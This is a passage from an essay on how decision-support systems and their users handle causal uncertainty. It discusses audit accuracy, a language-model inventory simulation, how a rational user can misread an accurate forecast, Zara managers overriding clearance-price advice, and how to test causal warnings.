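An auditor also has to tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 20 are sound because they rest on good trials and 80 are unsound because they rest on confounded records. An auditor that objects to 95% of both kinds issues 95 warnings, and 80% of them are correct. The manager already knew that 80% of the recommendations were unsound, so the audit adds nothing. If the auditor objected to 95% of the unsound recommendations but only 10% of the sound ones, 97% of its 78 warnings would be correct, and 18 of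 the 22 recommendations that passed would be sound.

To reach that standard, the auditor needs information that isn't in an ordinary log: how managers chose the deals, whether anyone randomized the visits, and what share of deals got a visit. With only the 1,000 deals, it could flag that managers might have sent the executive to committed buyers, but it couldn't determine whether they had. A company could require a person to enter the missing information for each recommendation. Ordinary software could then block any claim that an action "works" when nobody has run a trial, without relying on a language model's judgement.

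Even a correct audit may not improve the decision. Okumura scored whether an answer mentioned a causal problem, not whether the advice changed, so a model could pass by adding a paragraph about confounders without changing its plan.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) shows that language models can diagnose a problem correctly and still make a poor decision. Four models, including the newer Claude Sonnet 5, managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Hidden problems arose, such as port congestion or a failing supplier, and each week the models had to write down what they thought was happening. They identified 84–88% of the problems, usually within a week.

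The researchers set the scores so that a simple ordering rule that ignored every sign of trouble got 0, and a statistical method that used the same observations as the models got 1. The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two did worse than the simple rule. Those two recognized the problems slightly faster than the others, but they seem to have spent more on protection than it was worth. The test concerned hidden events, not confounding, so it isn't evidence about causal warnings in particular. But it suggests that a company should judge an auditor by the decisions that follow as well as by the problems it finds.

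### How a rational manager can misread an accurate forecast

People can also make mistakes after reading accurate information. Okumura cites a randomized trial of 758 consultants in which using AI for a task beyond its abilities lowered the quality of their judgement by 19 percentage points. The researchers who ran the trial blamed overreliance, which suggests that more careful users would have done better, although care isn't always enough.

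Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, studied a perfectly rational user who receives a forecast from a model that predicts outcomes without using the action as an input. Because the forecast contains information about past cases, the user first revises their beliefs about how people handled those cases and how well the action worked. The user then estimates the action's effect in the new case and chooses what to do.

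The same forecast can lead a doctor to opposite decisions, depending on how the doctor believes earlier patients were treated. Suppose a cancer patient is forecast to live for probably two months. If earlier patients received little treatment, a strong treatment might help. If they all received the strongest treatment available, it evidently doesn't achieve much, and the doctor may prefer to spare the patient its side effects.

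The executive's deals show how this can go wrong. The company won 37.5% of its 1,000 deals, and all the customers look alike in the log, so an outcome model forecasts 37.5% for every deal. This forecast is correct as long as managers go on as before. Suppose a manager knows that half the deals had a visit from the executive. The company won 28% of the deals without a visit, so the manager wrongly believes that any deal would have a 28% chance without one. The forecast is 9.5 percentage points higher than that, and only half the deals had a visit, so the manager concludes that each visit adds 19 points.

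A manager who knew that the deals would have had a 40% win rate without any visits would reach the right answer from the same forecast. The forecast is 2.5 points below 40%, and only half the deals are visited, so visits must lower the win rate of the visited deals by 5 points. The other manager also reasons correctly but starts with a false belief.

### What the simulations found

Nyberg and colleagues simulated a doctor who chooses between 10 and 20 units of chemotherapy. Each unit adds one month of life, so the larger dose adds 10 months more than the smaller one. The doctor gives the larger dose only if the expected gain exceeds 5 months. Earlier patients received 12 units and survived 16 months on average. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times for each belief they tested, each time with a new patient and a forecasting model trained on 1,000 new records.

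Forecasts helped doctors who were wrong only about the treatment's effect. For example, a doctor who thinks each unit adds 0.3 months expects the larger dose to add only 3 months more than the smaller one, and so chooses the smaller dose. In the researchers' equations, an average patient would live 4 months without treatment, so a forecast of 16 months means that 12 units added 12 months. The doctor learns that each unit adds a month and switches to the larger dose, which gives the patient 10 more months.

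Forecasts could do harm when doctors were wrong about how earlier patients had been treated. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that each unit adds a month, but is wrongly sure that earlier patients received an average of 30 units. The doctor then attributes the 12 extra months to 30 units, which works out to 0.4 months per unit. The expected gain from the larger dose falls to 4 months, so the doctor chooses the smaller dose and the patient loses 10 months. Without the forecast, the doctor would have chosen the larger dose. Any estimate of the average past dose above 24 units, twice the true figure, leads to the same wrong choice.

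Other mistaken beliefs mattered less. Errors about how long patients generally survive had to be extreme before they changed a decision. With a badly specified forecasting model, however, even moderate errors about what kind of patients were in the records could do harm. Varying the number of patient characteristics in the model from 2 to 32 made almost no difference.

The forecast was accurate and based on plenty of data, so these results concern doubt about causes. Nyberg and colleagues also show that a perfectly calibrated forecast can be equally consistent with a helpful treatment and a harmful one. In their example, one false belief about past treatment halves the expected outcome. Telling the user how people treated the earlier cases solves the problem, which is a good reason for the specimen message to say that about half the deals had a visit.

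Real managers don't update their beliefs as precisely as this simulated doctor, and the researchers modelled only a single forecast. The researchers suggest that before introducing a system, an organization could ask its future users what they believe about past cases, simulate their decisions with and without forecasts, and correct any belief that would cause harm. Nobody yet knows how well such simulations would predict people's actual decisions.

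Nyberg and colleagues' results suggest that giving a person the final say protects nobody if that person misunderstands where the forecast came from. This matters in high-risk uses of AI, where some people regard a human decision-maker as the safeguard. Nyberg and colleagues connect this view to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight.

### Why managers at Zara ignored price advice

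Managers often reject a system's advice for reasons that may have little to do with its quality. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines a system that recommended clearance prices at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer. The system had increased clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. Managers' pay depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations and allowed them to override any they disagreed with.

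In the winter sales of 2010, managers followed the system's advice on 61.0% of prices in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where franchisees did. When they didn't follow it, they usually charged less. The median price cut the system recommended in any week was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20%.

Before Zara had the system, managers cut a price when the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. They also merged price groups, which left them with fewer prices to set. These habits persisted after the system was introduced. Managers were about 1 percentage point more likely to override its advice for each extra week that the stock was likely to last. In countries with Zara's own stores, they were also 2.6 points more likely to override it for each additional price group. Franchise managers, however, followed the advice slightly more often when they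 had more prices to set.

Zara tried to draw managers' attention to revenue by changing what the system displayed. In 2011, the system began to show revenue to date as a percentage of what the stock would have brought in at full price. This had no detectable effect. In 2012, Zara added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of prices on which franchise managers followed the system's advice then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores.

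Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the advice least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern may be chance, because people with unusually high or low figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next.

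The finding may matter for the design of warnings, since a number seems to have had little influence on managers until they had something to compare it with. But the number measured revenue, not sampling uncertainty or doubt about cause and effect.

Higher uptake was probably good for Zara, because the pilot had given the company a reason to trust the advice. Revenue improved between 2010 and 2013 as adherence rose, but that is another correlation, and other things may have changed in those years. A company without a pilot shouldn't treat uptake as a sign of success. When managers followed the advice about the executive more often, their company won fewer deals.

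### When overriding the system helps

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, found that letting merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts override its decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides increased profit on products whose sales were still growing but reduced it on mature and declining ones.

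This is likely because a growing product has a short sales history, so merchants know things about it that the data don't yet show. Similarly, *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding the model when historical data were limited or conditions were especially uncertain. Overrides could do harm when managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

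For sampling uncertainty, these studies suggest trusting the manager more when the system has few relevant cases and the system more when it has many. This rule fails for doubts about cause and effect, because adding cases doesn't reduce them. A manager deciding whether to override the system therefore needs to know how people chose the past actions, as well as how many cases there are.

Overrides also bring selective uptake into the log, so a company that allows them should at least record the reasons for them.

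### Advice designed around what people already know

A company can also write its recommendations assuming that managers will override some of them. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 people. It also cites a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16 of the articles.

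Each player decided whether to hire each of 25 invented applicants, whose quality depended on their job role and personality type. Players saw only the role, and the software had only the personality type. Every engineer was a good hire, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. The best possible decisions based on either the role or the personality type alone would be right 76% of the time.

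| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Most accurate prediction, but none for unclear personality types | 78.8% |
| Best advice for sales and communications applicants | 81.6% |
| Best advice for sales and communications applicants, but none for unclear types | 80.1% |

The recommendations that worked best did not take engineers into account, because players already knew to hire them. For one personality type, the software advised against hiring, although most applicants of that type were good. The good ones were largely engineers, and players could overrule the advice for them. These recommendations did better than the most accurate predictions because players overrode them in the right cases, and would have done worse if players had followed every one.

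The version in the last row should have been the best, since an ideal player using it would have made only one mistake in 25 decisions. But real players did no better with it than with the simpler version, possibly because it was harder to understand. Of the 961 players who received recommendations, 376 got at least one question wrong about how their version worked, and the benefits were clearer among the others.

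The game shows the value of combining two sources of information, but players didn't have to work out what caused quality, because they had a chart that showed exactly how role and personality type determined it. A sales manager has no such chart for executive visits, so overrides based on private knowledge of the buyers could make decisions worse.

### How to test a causal warning

None of the experiments above showed managers a range for an action's effect or an explanation of how confounding might have produced the apparent effect. The results at Zara suggest that it helps to give people something to compare a number with, and the hiring game results suggest that it helps to keep the advice simple. Neither set of results shows whether the specimen message would work.

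A company that sells such a system could test this with a randomized experiment on its customers' managers. Each manager would read about a few invented decisions and choose what to do. One group would see only the recommendation and a confidence score, another would also see the margin for sampling uncertainty, and a third would see the specimen message. Other groups could see the same doubt expressed as a range, in words, or as a number of deals out of 100.

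The decisions should include some based on confounded records and some based on a good trial. A useful warning makes managers less willing to act on the confounded records but about as willing to act on the trial. If it makes them more hesitant about both, they have learned only to distrust the system.

Such an experiment needn't be large. If 80% of managers would adopt the executive's visits after seeing a confidence score and 60% after seeing the specimen message, about 80 managers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same design would work for language models, with the data included in every version of the question and evidence that does support the action in some scenarios.
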